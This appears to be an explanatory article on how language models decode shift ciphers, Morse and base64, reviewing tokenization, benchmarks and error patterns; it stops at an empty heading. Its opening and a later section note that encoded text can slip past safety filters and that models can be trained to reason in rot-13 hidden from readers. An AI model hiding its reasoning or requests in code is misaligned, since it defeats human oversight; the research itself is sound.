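# How well language models work with ciphers and encodings, and what limits them

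## Codes, tokens and the ways a model can work on them

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, after training on an enormous amount of text. Much of that text comes from the internet, where codes are common. Users of puzzle forums post spoilers in a letter-shifting cipher, email software encodes attachments in base64, and hobbyists write out Morse code. Models pick up some skill with such codes from training, but it is uneven.

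Researchers measure how well models handle codes partly because codes are a clean test of step-by-step work, since anyone can generate new examples and check the answers mechanically. The other reason is safety. A request in code may get past a filter that only recognises plain language, and a model that can write in code could hide its text from the people who are supposed to read it.

### One message in four forms

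Here is a short message as plaintext (the readable version) and in three codes.

| Form | Message |
|---|---|
| Plaintext | `meet at noon` |
| rot-3 | `phhw dw qrrq` |
| Morse | `-- . . - / .- - / -. --- --- -.` |
| Base64 | `bWVldCBhdCBub29u` |

Rot-3 moves every letter three places forward in the alphabet. It preserves spaces, word lengths and double letters, as when "meet" becomes "phhw". Morse gives each letter its own sequence of dots and dashes, and the sequences differ in length, with one dot for e and three dashes for o. Base64 regroups the bits that represent the text so that every three characters become four. Word boundaries disappear, and the same letter can be encoded differently depending on its position in its group of three.

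Morse and base64 are encodings, which are fixed, public ways of rewriting text that anyone can reverse once they know which one was used. Rot-3 is a cipher because it depends on a key, the number 3. A reader who recognises a shift cipher but doesn't know the key has 25 shifts to try. The distinction is less clear for rot-13, which is formally a cipher but has a key that is common knowledge. Since 13 is half of 26, the same shift also encodes and decodes. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), a study of how training on next-word prediction shapes a model's strengths and weaknesses, describes puzzle groups that post hints in rot-13 to prevent people from reading them by accident, rather than to keep them secret.

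Shift ciphers are only one small family of ciphers. *CipherBank* (Li, Pei and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 2,358 decryption problems, also includes transposition ciphers and the Vigenère cipher. Transposition ciphers keep the letters but change their order (the message above, written backwards, is "noon ta teem"). The Vigenère cipher uses a keyword to vary the size of the shift from letter to letter.

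### What reaches the model

A person decoding "phhw" reads the letters p, h, h, w, but a language model usually doesn't receive them one by one. A separate program, the tokenizer, first cuts the text into tokens and replaces each token with its number in a fixed list. *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) describes the most common way of building that list, byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the pair that occurs most often in a large body of text into a new unit. GPT-4o's tokenizer has about 200,000 entries. Common words usually have their own entry, but the tokenizer splits most rare strings into shorter pieces.

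The essay *LLMs can't see pixels or characters* examines a question that models became notorious for getting wrong, how many r's there are in "strawberry". GPT-4o receives the question as eight numbers, one of which, 101830, represents "strawberry" and the space before it. Rot-13 turns "strawberry" into "fgenjoreel". Hardly anyone writes that string, so it has no token of its own and the tokenizer splits it into several fragments. Where it splits depends on which short runs of letters were common in the text used to build the tokenizer. The two words correspond letter for letter, but the model receives one as a single number and the other as a short series of different numbers, and nothing in those numbers shows that f stands for s.

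Tokenizers can split even plain text in ways that look arbitrary. According to the guide *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer* (2025), the GPT-2 tokenizer splits the word "Tokenization" into two tokens, and it treats 127 as one token but 677 as two.

Over longer passages, enciphered text consistently takes far more tokens than plain English. Zychlinski and Kainan ran 613 characters of Martin Luther King's "I have a dream" speech through GPT-4o's tokenizer. The English came to 128 tokens and the rot-3 version to 294, a drop from about 4.8 characters per token to 2.1. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025) found a similar ratio with GPT-4's tokenizer. Caesar cipher text averaged 2.48 times as many tokens as the plaintext, and text in the Bacon cipher, which spells each letter as a group of five symbols, averaged 7.93 times as many. The extra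 tokens give a model more to process, but each shorter token also hides fewer letters, so the added length isn't purely a handicap.

*SUBTOKENTEST* (Hou, Hu and Zhang, 2026), a benchmark of tasks that depend on single characters, breaks shifting a word into steps. To encipher, a model has to spell its tokens out into letters and substitute each one. To decipher, it has to substitute each letter and then put the letters back together into words. A model can't read a token's spelling from the token itself, but it can learn the spelling from its training text.

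### Four tasks under one name

"Can it read rot-13?" sounds like one question, but people use it for at least four tasks.

The simplest way for a model to work on a code is to transcribe it with a known rule. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy, 2024) gives the example of "FDW". A solver told that the cipher is rot-3 moves each letter back three places and gets "CAT". Encoding is the same task in the other direction.

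Some tests also require the model to find the rule or key. CipherBank gives it three pairs of plaintext and ciphertext, from which it must work out the cipher and then decrypt a new ciphertext. The test in the blog post *Why does Claude Speak Byzantine Music Notation?* (2025) gave no examples. It shifted every character of a message by an unstated distance along Unicode, the standard numbering of the world's characters, and the model had to recover the original.

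A model can also answer a question posed in code. For *Can Large Language Models Understand Caesar Cipher?*, Sweigart (2026) sent several chatbots a rot-13 message in April 2026 that asked whether they could understand it and, if so, to call the sender Christopher. A fitting reply counts as success, which is a looser standard than an accurate transcript because a model could get a letter or two wrong and still call the sender Christopher. A model can also fail for reasons unrelated to decoding. The message triggered the safety filters on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which paused the chat, so the test doesn't measure that model's skill.

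The last task is doing the intermediate work in code. Fang and Marks (2025), in *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, wanted a model that would reason in rot-13 and answer in English. One of their questions starts from the first American woman in space and asks which city is the capital of her home state. The model has to get to Sally Ride and then to California, with both steps in rot-13, before it answers. Simply asking for this didn't work with the open models they tried, DeepSeek-R1 among them, even when the question was the capital of Hawaii, and they had to train a model specially. (Claude 3.5 Haiku could do it on request.)

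That result contrasts with CipherBank, where DeepSeek-R1 decoded 73% of the rot-13 problems perfectly from three examples. The comparison is rough because the two tests differ in more than the task, but it suggests that a model can translate a code fairly well without being able to work in it.

### Three conditions

Each task also changes with what the model may do before it answers.

A model that writes out no reasoning has to do all the spelling, shifting and reassembling inside the network as it produces each token of the answer. The Byzantine music test enforced this with an instruction to give the decoded message and "absolutely nothing else".

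A model can write out its decoding steps before it answers. Prabhakar and colleagues ran the same decoding problems with and without these steps. Their standard prompt showed one solved example, "fgnl" becoming "stay". The longer prompt also showed how each letter was decoded (f to s, g to t, n to a, l to y) and included an instruction to go one letter at a time. Writing the letters out separately breaks the computation into small steps and gives each letter its own token.

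Tool use means the model writes and runs a program. A program of a few lines can shift letters reliably, so a score with tool use mostly reflects whether the model recognised the code and wrote the right program.

| Task | No written reasoning | Written reasoning | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known rule | Gives the decoded text at once | Shifts letter by letter in writing | Runs a program that applies the rule |
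| Unknown rule or key | Infers the rule and decodes at once | Tries out guesses in writing | Runs a program that tries many keys |
| Question in code | Replies at once | Decodes in writing, then replies | Decodes by program, then replies |
| Intermediate work in code | Cannot arise: there is no intermediate text | Writes its steps in code, then answers | Uses a program to put its steps into code |

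Results are not always easy to assign to a column. Sweigart presents his test as evidence that even "instant" models can read a Caesar cipher. But OpenAI's Instant 5.2 displayed seven seconds of thinking before it replied, and DeepSeek's instant model spent 21 seconds writing out nearly the whole message letter by letter, so those two replies belong under written reasoning.

### Reading a score

Most of the tests use one or both of two measures. One is exact match, the share of answers that are right in every character. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) gives two answers from GPT-4o for a cipher with a shift of 6. When asked to decode "muuj jkkjy hxotm pue", the model wrote out the letter mappings and correctly answered "good deeds bring joy". When asked to encode the phrase, it skipped the steps and wrongly answered "muut jkkjy hxotm puze". Exact match for the two answers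 is therefore 50%.

Edit similarity gives partial credit. It counts the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that would correct the answer (the Levenshtein distance, *d*), and compares that with the length of the longer string:

edit similarity = 1 − *d* / (length of the longer string)

GPT-4o's faulty ciphertext needs two edits to correct it, changing a t to j and deleting a z. It is 21 characters long and the correct version is 20, so its similarity is 1 − 2/21, or about 0.90. The faulty text decodes to "goon deeds bring joty".

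Both measures can be misleading. Exact-match scores fall as messages get longer, even if accuracy per character stays the same. CipherBank's plaintexts average 134 characters, and a model that got each character right 99% of the time, with independent errors, would get only about 26% of messages that long fully right. Edit similarity ignores meaning, so "meet at nine" scores 0.75 against "meet at noon" even though the time is wrong.

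A model's measured skill at a code can depend on the metric and on how much reasoning the model is allowed, even when the model, problems and rules stay the same. Hou and colleagues gave OpenAI's o4-mini the same set of Morse and Caesar problems with a low and a high allowance for reasoning. The high setting used about seven times as many tokens and raised exact match from 14% to 38%, but edit similarity rose only from 0.84 to 0.88.

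Small changes to the task matter as much. Li and colleagues reran some of their problems with the cipher's name added to the prompt, so the model still had to find any key and do the decoding. DeepSeek-R1 gained 31.81 points and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 5.30. They took this to suggest that chat models rely on surface patterns, while reasoning models can use guidance. A more ordinary explanation for Claude's small gain is that it may often have identified the cipher from the examples, since it already had the best overall score without the hint. The name would then have added little information, and Claude's remaining errors would have come from the decoding. Under either explanation, much of DeepSeek-R1's apparent trouble with decoding was trouble identifying the cipher.

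A low score under one condition is also weak evidence of what a model could do under another. *Embers of Autoregression* mostly tests models without special prompting, and it limits its claims to the form "for LLMs, X is harder than Y" rather than claiming that a model can't do X.

### Four candidate limits

A model's failure could have any of four causes, or several at once. The model may lack usable access to the letters inside its tokens. It may get each step right nearly every time and still make a mistake somewhere in a message that takes hundreds of steps. It may favor likely text, and so write a common word or a sensible sentence where the ciphertext spells something odder. Or the ciphertext may contain too little information to single out one plaintext, in which case any solver, human or machine, can only guess.

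## Shift ciphers

Researchers have come closest to separating these causes with shift ciphers. The method for undoing a shift is the same for all 25 keys, so an experimenter can vary the key or the word while keeping the method fixed. Changing the key affects both how often the cipher appeared in the model's training data and how far each letter has to move, while changing the word affects how likely the answer is as English. Nearly all of these tests state the key in the prompt, so they don't measure whether a model can find it.

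### Rot-13 and rot-2 in 2023

The best-known result is from *Embers of Autoregression*, which tested the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The prompt gave the shift and one example sentence with its encoding, then asked the model to decode another sentence. GPT-4 decoded the rot-13 version of "Well, if they don't come, so be it" exactly, but decoded the rot-2 version as "Well, if there isn't cake, to be it".

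The full test used 100 sentences from the news site Global Voices at every shift from 1 to 25. GPT-4 decoded 82% of them at rot-1, 76% at rot-3 and about half at rot-13. It decoded less than 3% at each of the remaining shifts, including 2% at rot-2. GPT-3.5 decoded 21% at rot-13 and none at any other shift.

How often each shift appears in training text, not how difficult it is, explains why a model can undo shifts of 1 and 3 but not 2. Rot-13 is about 60 times as common as rot-2 in internet text, and in a count of C4, a large public collection of web pages, shifts of 1, 3 and 13 were far more common than all others. Rot-1 is the obvious first example for a tutorial, rot-3 is associated with Julius Caesar, and rot-13 is used on puzzle forums.

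Frequency and accuracy don't match perfectly. Rot-13 is by far the most common shift in C4, yet GPT-4 did better on rot-1 and rot-3. The study suggests that GPT-4's training text had a different mix of forums and tutorials than C4. Short shifts may also be inherently easier, which later work supports.

The errors probably don't come from difficulty identifying the letters inside tokens. The same study tested both models on spelling 1,000 single-token words, and GPT-4 got 99.9% right. This is weaker evidence about ciphertext, which is split into unusual fragments, but rot-13 text is split that way too, and GPT-4 could often decode it.

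### The pull of likely text

GPT-4's mistakes had a pattern. They were usually good English, and often better English than the right answer.

*Embers of Autoregression* explains this with Bayes' rule. For a given ciphertext,

P(plaintext | ciphertext) ∝ P(ciphertext | plaintext) × P(plaintext)

The last factor is how likely the plaintext is as text, independent of the ciphertext. With a known shift it shouldn't matter, because the factor before it is 1 for the correct plaintext and 0 for all others. But a model that has learned the cipher imperfectly will give some weight to several plaintexts, so the likelier ones have an advantage. This describes the problem the model has to solve, and the network may not actually multiply these two numbers.

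To test the idea, the researchers made three versions of their sentences. They changed "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" into the grammatical but improbable "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" by substituting words of the same length, then shuffled that into "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" They encoded all three versions with rot-13, and a language model assigned about equally low probabilities to the three sets of ciphertexts. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 51% on the original sentences to 13% on the shuffled ones.

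In a second experiment, the researchers predicted which mistake the models would make. They replaced one word in each ordinary sentence with a similar word that made little sense there, then enciphered the sentence in rot-13. When GPT-4 decoded the sentences, it tended to restore the original word. A need to collaborate with "otters" became a need to collaborate with "others", a bridge of their "owl" became a bridge of their "own", and a "beige" responsibility became a "big" one. Both models wrote the original, more likely word more often than the correct replacement. This tendency would be useful if the odd word were a typing error, but here it made the decoded text wrong.

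The worse a model is at a cipher, the more its answers depend on which text is likely regardless of the input. GPT-4's answers were on average 3.4 single-character edits away from the correct text in rot-13 and 68.4 edits away in rot-10, where many were famous quotations. For example, it decoded a sentence about a doctor of humanities as the opening of "To be or not to be". Some rot-2 errors instead used words related to the instructions, which had mentioned ciphers and decoding. "This decision was influenced by the political climate of the time" came out as "This decryption was engineered by the programming language of the time", which isn't likelier English.

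Fluent output is weak evidence that a model has decoded a message correctly, because a model that fails to decode it tends to produce fluent text instead.

### Seven letters and 25 shifts

In those tests the models mostly answered without writing out their steps. Prabhakar and colleagues designed a data set to find out what remains of the problem when a model does write them out.

They built seven-letter strings from a three-letter token followed by a four-letter token, so that every plaintext was exactly two tokens long for GPT-4. They scored each string by the probability that GPT-2, a small older model, gives it in the sentence 'The word is "..."', and sorted the strings into five bins from likely to unlikely. The top bin has words such as "mariner", "shrines" and "paywall". The bottom bin has strings such as "xcbrouw" and "levjspx". With 100 strings per bin and 25 shifts, each prompt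 gave 12,500 problems. (The control on tokens covers only the plaintext. Each shift turns "mariner" into a different string, which the tokenizer may split differently.)

They compared four prompts. Two were the standard prompt, with its one solved example, and the longer letter-by-letter version (the letter prompt from here on). The other two brought in numbers:

- The arithmetic prompt had the model turn each letter into a number, subtract the shift, wrap around at 26 and turn the result back into a letter. It also supplied the numbering of the alphabet.
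- The number prompt dropped letters altogether. The model got a sequence such as 5, 6, 13, 11, subtracted 13 from each entry with the same wrap-around, and answered 18, 19, 0, 24. With a as 0 and z as 25, this is "fgnl" becoming "stay", but neither word appears.

GPT-4 scored zero at most shifts with the standard prompt and averaged 32% with the letter prompt. It did better with the arithmetic prompt and was nearly perfect at every shift with the number prompt. Most of its few failures with the number prompt were answers that reached the length limit before they were complete. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B showed similar trends on the standard and letter prompts.

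An average of 32% sounds worse than it is, since one bad letter in seven spoils the word. If each letter is right with probability *p* and the errors are independent, then

*p*⁷ = 0.32, so *p* = 0.32^(1/7) ≈ 0.85

GPT-4 would then get about 85% of letters right, far above the roughly 4% expected from blind guessing. This estimate assumes that letter errors are independent, but a model that shifted a whole word in the wrong direction would get all seven letters wrong. Accuracy per letter would be only 32% if every failure were like that, and 90% if every failed word had just one wrong letter. The 85% is a reasonable middle figure, and it averages over easy and hard shifts.

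GPT-4 needed to write down the decoded letters because it couldn't keep track of seven unwritten ones. Prabhakar and colleagues also ran a version in which GPT-4 had to follow the same steps but write an asterisk in place of each decoded letter. In one variant, they asked it to think of the right letter without writing it down. Accuracy fell back to roughly the level of the standard prompt, and the answers included words like "encryption" and "Instagram".

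GPT-4 did about as well as before even when the researchers replaced the decoded letters in the worked example with random ones, or labelled a rot-14 example as rot-13. It seems to have taken the layout from the example and the rule from the cipher's name.

### Three influences on accuracy

To find out what drove GPT-4's successes with the letter prompt, Prabhakar and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, a standard model of how several factors change the odds of a yes-or-no outcome. For a word enciphered with shift *n*, it has the form

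log odds(correct) = b₀ + b₁ · log P(ciphertext) + b₂ · log P(plaintext) + b₃ · frequency(*n*) + b₄ · *n* + b₅ · min(*n*, 26 − *n*)

The two probabilities come from GPT-2, and frequency(*n*) is how often that shift occurs in C4. Every factor except the probability of the ciphertext had a statistically significant effect, with p-values below 10⁻¹⁵. With thousands of trials, p-values that small rule out chance but don't measure how large an effect is. The raw scores are more useful for that. In rot-13, GPT-4 got 70% of the most likely words right and 26% of the least likely ones.

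So the probability of the output matters even when the model spells out its steps. In the regression, accuracy also depended on how many places each letter has to move. A solver can undo a shift of 25 by moving each letter back 25 places or forward one. The last term, min(*n*, 26 − *n*), is the number of places in the shorter route, which is 4 for both rot-4 and rot-22 and reaches its maximum of 13 at rot-13. GPT-4's accuracy fell as the shift grew from 1 to 12 and recovered towards 25, as one would expect if it often took the shorter route and risked an error with each place moved. The shift *n* also had an effect of its own, which would make sense if GPT-4 was better in one direction than in the other.

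Prabhakar and colleagues found more direct evidence in GPT-4's output. They worked out which shift the model had actually applied to each letter in rot-20 to rot-23, and found peaks at the correct shift and at its mirror image, 26 minus the correct shift. In rot-22, for example, the ciphertext letter o can be decoded by going back 22 places or forward 4, both of which give s. A solver that goes back 4 instead gets k. Some of the errors that look random came from confusing the direction in this way.

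Accuracy jumps at rot-13 with both the letter prompt and the arithmetic prompt, though rot-13 would be the hardest shift if only the number of steps mattered. Prabhakar and colleagues attribute the jump to memorization, because 13 is the most common shift online. That is probably right, but rot-13 has another advantage that the regression doesn't include. It undoes itself, so a solver that confuses the directions still gets the right answer. The jump may therefore overstate the effect of familiarity. The earlier study supports that effect without relying on rot-13, since GPT-4 scored 76% on rot-3 and 2% on rot-2, and neither shift undoes itself.

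Small models also appear to favour certain shifts. *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (Cheng, Griffiths and Snell, 2026) gave three of them random strings of letters and asked which shift had produced each one. A random string has no plaintext, so every answer is equally good, but all three models showed clear preferences. Gemma 3 4B concentrated most of its guesses around a single shift, which the paper tentatively connects with Caesar's shift of 3, while Llama 3.2 3B spread its guesses more widely and leaned towards larger shifts. Naming a shift is a different task from undoing one, but the result fits the idea that models are biased towards some keys before they see the ciphertext.

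### Right answers after wrong steps

When a model decodes a seven-letter word letter by letter, it writes the seven letters and then joins them into a final answer, which may not match the letters it wrote. Prabhakar and colleagues compared the letters with the final answer for 100 likely and 100 unlikely words in rot-4 and in rot-13.

| Words and shift | Letters right, answer right | Letters right, answer wrong | Letters wrong, answer right | Letters wrong, answer wrong |
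|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely, rot-4 | 19 | 7 | 34 | 40 |
| Likely, rot-13 | 15 | 1 | 55 | 29 |
| Unlikely, rot-4 | 7 | 14 | 1 | 78 |
| Unlikely, rot-13 | 7 | 9 | 19 | 65 |

For likely words in rot-13, GPT-4 got 70 answers right, but in 55 of those cases the letters it wrote before the answer contained at least one mistake. A sequence with six correct letters and one incorrect letter counts as wrong. If the letters spell "staz", a model that favours English words will write "stay", which is usually right when the plaintext is a common word.

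The same habit hurts accuracy on unlikely words. In rot-4, GPT-4 wrote all seven letters correctly for 21 unlikely words but then gave a different final answer for 14 of them. When it got letters wrong, its final answer was still correct for only one of 79 unlikely words, compared with 34 of 74 likely words.

How likely a word was hardly affected the letters GPT-4 wrote. Out of 100 words in each group, it got every letter right for 26 likely and 21 unlikely words in rot-4, and for 16 of each in rot-13. The gap of five could easily be chance. In these four conditions, a word's likelihood therefore seems to matter almost entirely in the last step, when the model assembles the word. The same goes for the cipher's familiarity. GPT-4's letters were, if anything, worse in rot-13 than in rot-4, as expected from the larger shift, but its final answers were much better.

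Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that those better answers came from the model having two routes to the plaintext in rot-13. It can read off the letters it has just written, or it can go straight from ciphertext to plaintext from memory, and the second route can correct the first. The strongest evidence for this is the 19 in the bottom row. Guessing a common word can't repair "jsxrouw", so something other than likely English must have supplied the missing letters. In rot-4, where a memorized route is much less plausible, the corresponding number is 1.

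Prabhakar and colleagues write that GPT-4's final answers were generally less accurate than the letters it decoded would have been if simply joined together. In this table, that is true only for unlikely words in rot-4. In the other three rows, the final answers are more accurate, and much more so for likely words. The statement and the table could both be right, since the statement covers all the shifts and the table only two, but the table illustrates the statement poorly.

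These counts also affect how to interpret the 85% accuracy per letter, which was calculated from final answers and so includes rescues and spoiled words. The written letters were all correct in 16% to 26% of words, which implies an accuracy of about 77% to 82% per letter under the same independence assumption.

### Numbers instead of letters

GPT-4 scored almost perfectly when the shift cipher task used numbers instead of letters. Prabhakar and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 had the core reasoning abilities that a shift cipher needs, so its failures with letters show that it wasn't purely following rules in its written reasoning. The gap between the two scores does not by itself show that tokenization caused those failures.

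Swapping letters for numbers changes several things at once, so a difference in results can't be attributed to any one of them. The number prompt removes the problem with letters, since each entry stands by itself between commas and the model never has to split a token or build a word. But it also changes the steps. With letters, the model has to turn f into s in one step, doing the counting inside the network, whereas with numbers it writes out 5 − 13, wraps around and gets 18. Subtraction is also far more familiar from training text than counting 17 places back through the alphabet. And no sequence of numbers is a common word, so the model's bias toward likely text has little effect.

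The arithmetic prompt allows a partial check because it keeps the letters and adds written subtraction. Accuracy was higher than with the letter prompt, so part of the original difficulty was counting without writing out the steps. But accuracy was still lower than with the number prompt, and it still jumped at rot-13. Subtracting 13 is no easier than subtracting 12, so the jump must come from the letters in some way.

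Difficulty with "the letters" could mean difficulty reading them from the ciphertext, looking up their numbers, or joining them into an answer. Reading them seems to be the smallest problem. Prabhakar and colleagues chose strong models partly so that copying errors, including errors in copying letters from the encoded text, would be rare. If GPT-4 could list the ciphertext's letters correctly, it had already separated the tokens into letters before it made its mistakes. The table above suggests that the difficulty is in joining the letters. A cleaner test of tokenization would keep the letters, words and prompt the same and change only whether the ciphertext has spaces between its letters.

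This evidence doesn't rule out tokenization as a cause of errors when a model has to answer immediately. The model can't list the letters first, so GPT-4's near-zero scores could come from tokenization, from having to count without writing out the steps, or from both.

### Models trained to reason

GPT-4 wrote out steps because it was prompted to. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, which it had trained by reinforcement learning to produce a long chain of reasoning before every answer. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, ran several of the 2023 tests on o1.

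OpenAI's o1 was much better at shift ciphers than GPT-4, but it made the same kind of mistake. Its accuracy ranged from 92% when the answer was a likely sentence to 47% when it was an unlikely one. GPT-4's accuracy had ranged from 51% to 13% in the 2023 study, so o1 did about as well on unlikely sentences as GPT-4 had done on likely ones.

With o1, the accuracy gap between common and rare shifts nearly closed. McCoy and colleagues found about the same accuracy on rot-13 and the rarer rot-12 when the plaintext was likely, but higher accuracy on rot-13 when it was less likely. Even where accuracy was equal, o1 used far more reasoning tokens on rot-12. So familiarity still made the task easier, but when a model can reason for as long as it likes, an unfamiliar shift increases the reasoning it uses before it reduces accuracy.

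OpenAI showed users how many reasoning tokens o1 had used but not the reasoning itself, so McCoy and colleagues could only speculate about where in the process the preference for likely text affected its answers. The preference might affect each step as o1 writes it, as it does in other models. Or, if o1 compares several lines of reasoning, it might favour the one that ends in a plausible sentence.

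*Strategy-Induct* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) reports scores for a wider range of models, tested on 25 words from Prabhakar and colleagues' most likely bin at each of the 25 shifts. When given a short description of the task and asked to reason step by step, Llama 3.1 405B got 44%, GPT-4o got 80% and OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini got 98% at its highest setting. GPT-4o mini got 77%, far more than the much larger Llama models, so size alone doesn't explain the ranking. Because the test used only likely words, the fair comparison for GPT-4 is its 53% on likely rot-4 words and 70% on likely rot-13 words, not its overall 32%.

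Chen and colleagues mainly wanted to find better instructions. They had each model write out strategies for three sample problems and then turn those into general instructions for the task. This raised GPT-4o to 85% and Llama 3.1 405B to 61%, and the largest models gained more on the less common shifts. Chen and colleagues think the new instructions helped models handle the wrap-around from one end of the alphabet to the other. Some errors involved particular letters, as in rot-10, where GPT-4o often gave the wrong positions for s and t, the 19th and 20th letters.

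By the same arithmetic as before, 98.4% accuracy on seven-letter words means about 99.8% accuracy per letter. At that rate, roughly one in five 100-letter messages would still contain a mistake.

### GardenBench in August 2026

The tests so far all shift every letter by the same amount, and most use real words or sentences. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026), a set of small tests run repeatedly to track changes in models, includes ten cipher problems that make both memory and guessing less useful.

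Some of the hidden words contain a deliberate spelling mistake, to test whether a model gives the word as written or corrects it. The "otters" experiment tested the same thing in an easier setting. The rules also vary. The simplest published example numbers the alphabet from 0 to 25 and replaces *x* with 25 − *x*, which swaps a with z, b with y and so on, so "HOZBVW" decodes to "SLAYED". This is Atbash, an old cipher that is less common online than Caesar's. In 2025, *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* found that o4-mini, a reasoning model, was much better at Atbash than GPT-4o, though not as good as Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

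Other problems use an affine rule, which multiplies before it shifts:

*f*(*x*) = (*ax* + *b*) mod 26

If *a* = 5 and *b* = 8, c (2) becomes s (18), a (0) becomes i (8), and t (19) becomes z (25), because 5 × 19 + 8 = 103, which leaves a remainder of 25 when divided by 26. "Cat" therefore becomes "siz". To reverse this, a solver subtracts 8 and multiplies by 21, since 5 × 21 is one more than a multiple of 26. Counting along the alphabet doesn't work because neighbouring letters don't stay neighbours. There are 312 usable pairs of *a* and *b*, compared with 25 shifts, and a model's training data is unlikely to contain many examples of any particular pair. In a third type of problem, the shift depends on the letter's position. If the first letter moves one place, the second two and the third three, "cat" becomes "dcw", and the same letter can be enciphered differently each time it appears.

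The models had no tools or solved examples and had to return only the decoded word. These are their average scores on the cipher problems for 17 to 31 August 2026.

| Correct | Models |
|---|---|
| 100% | GPT-5.5 |
| 99% | DeepSeek V4 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| 97% | Qwen 3.8 |
| 95% | GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.5 Flash |
| 93% | Kimi K2 |
| 91% | Kimi K3 |
| 85% | Claude Opus 5, Qwen 3.7 Plus |
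| 84% | Command A+ |
| 73% | Claude Sonnet 5 |
| 15% | Claude Fable 5 |
| 11% | GPT-5.4 Mini |
| 2% | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| 0% | Command R+ |

The models in the top half of the table do much better than GPT-4 did in 2023, when it couldn't undo a shift of 2. A model can't score 99% on these problems by recalling rot-13 or by preferring real words. For short words under a stated rule, the best models of mid-2026 had more or less overcome both the bias toward likely text and the dependence on familiar shifts. These problems don't test long messages.

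Small differences in the table mean little because there are only ten cipher problems. Most models ran daily and the more expensive ones less often, but the problems were the same each time, so the repeats measure how consistent a model is rather than how well it would do on new ciphers. Answers that took over five minutes counted as failures, which happened to Kimi K2 on about 8% of tasks across the whole benchmark. All the cipher problems share one score, so a model at 85% might be failing on affine rules, misspelled words or something else.

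The lowest scores need even more care, especially Claude Fable 5's. It was the most expensive model in the benchmark and scored 76% on the logic puzzles, and two cheaper Claude models decoded most of the ciphers, so it very likely could too. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues marked answers wrong if they included reasoning, even when the decoded word was right, and they report that Anthropic's models often added reasoning after being told not to. This probably explains Claude Fable 5's low score. Chen and colleagues found a similar problem with o3-mini, whose score on the same shift ciphers fell from 98% to 25% when a different prompt led it to put its answers in the wrong format.

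## Base64

Base64 is harder to work out mentally than a shift cipher because one Base64 character can encode parts of two letters. Even so, by early 2024 ordinary chatbots could answer questions written in it.

### Regrouping the bits

A computer stores plain English text as one byte per character, and a byte is a number from 0 to 255 written with eight bits. Base64 writes the same bits with 64 printable characters, each of which carries six bits because 2⁶ is 64. A to Z stand for 0 to 25, a to z for 26 to 51, the digits for 52 to 61, and + and / for 62 and 63. Three bytes make 24 bits, so they become four Base64 characters.

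Here is "Cat" worked by hand.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Bytes | 67, 97, 116 |
| Bits in eights | 01000011 01100001 01110100 |
| Same bits in sixes | 010000 110110 000101 110100 |
| Values | 16, 54, 5, 52 |
| Base64 | `Q2F0` |

The same rule works as arithmetic on the three bytes *b*₁, *b*₂ and *b*₃, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down:

- *c*₁ = ⌊*b*₁ / 4⌋
- *c*₂ = 16 · (*b*₁ mod 4) + ⌊*b*₂ / 16⌋
- *c*₃ = 4 · (*b*₂ mod 16) + ⌊*b*₃ / 64⌋
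- *c*₄ = *b*₃ mod 64

The second Base64 character for "Cat" combines bits from "C" (67) and "a" (97). Dividing 67 by 4 leaves a remainder of 3, and 16 goes into 97 six times, so the value is 16 × 3 + 6 = 54, which is the character "2". The third character also combines bits from two letters, "a" and "t".

Adding an x in front of "Cat" shifts every letter one place, so the first group becomes "xCa" and the t is left over. The encoder pads the t's eight bits with zeros to make twelve, writes them as two characters and adds two equals signs to complete the group of four. The result, `eENhdA==`, shares no characters with `Q2F0`, the encoding of "Cat".

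| Plaintext | Base64 | Part that "Cat" fixes, whatever surrounds it |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | `Q2F0` | `Q2F0` |
| xCat | `eENhdA==` | `Nhd` |
| xxCat | `eHhDYXQ=` | `DYX` |
| xxxCat | `eHh4Q2F0` | `Q2F0` |

Adding three letters before a word leaves its base64 pattern unchanged, so every word has three possible patterns, depending on how many characters come before it.

### What a model could learn by heart

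Converting base64 by hand is slow but not difficult. A model has the usual difficulty of identifying which characters its tokens contain. It also has to keep track of where each group of four characters begins, although the tokenizer doesn't split the text at those points, and regroup bits that don't appear in its input.

On the other hand, models see a great deal of base64 in training. *Fast Forgiving Base64 Decoding with SIMD Instructions* (2026), a paper on fast decoding programs, takes its test data from internet domain records, emails and the logos on two search engines' pages. Most base64 of this kind can't teach a model to decode, since the bytes of a logo aren't text and nobody prints the plaintext beside them. Pages that show a message in both forms are more useful. Hartmann (2024), in *LLMs Understand Base64*, points to the many tutorials that do this. A model that has to predict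 missing text on such pages can either memorize every example or learn the rule, and Hartmann argues that training favours the rule because it is so much more compact. (He describes training as filling in masked words, not as predicting the next token, but the argument carries over.)

That argument is about which solution would be efficient, and it leaves out a third possibility, memorizing common fragments. The start of a message always has the same alignment, so any message that begins with "What is" begins with `V2hhdCBpcy` in base64. Both of Hartmann's demonstration questions, "What is 2 + 3?" and one about the capital of Finland, start with those ten characters. Data records in JSON, a format programs use to exchange information, usually open with a curly bracket, a quotation mark and a letter, and in base64 that opening always starts with `eyJ`. A common word in the middle of a message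 can be encoded in only three ways, which is few enough to learn.

A model that had memorized many such fragments could decode much familiar text but would fail on unfamiliar text. A tester can't tell from a chatbot's answers to easy questions in base64 whether it recalls fragments or applies the decoding rule. To find out, the tester needs text whose encoding can't have been on the internet.

### Base64Bench

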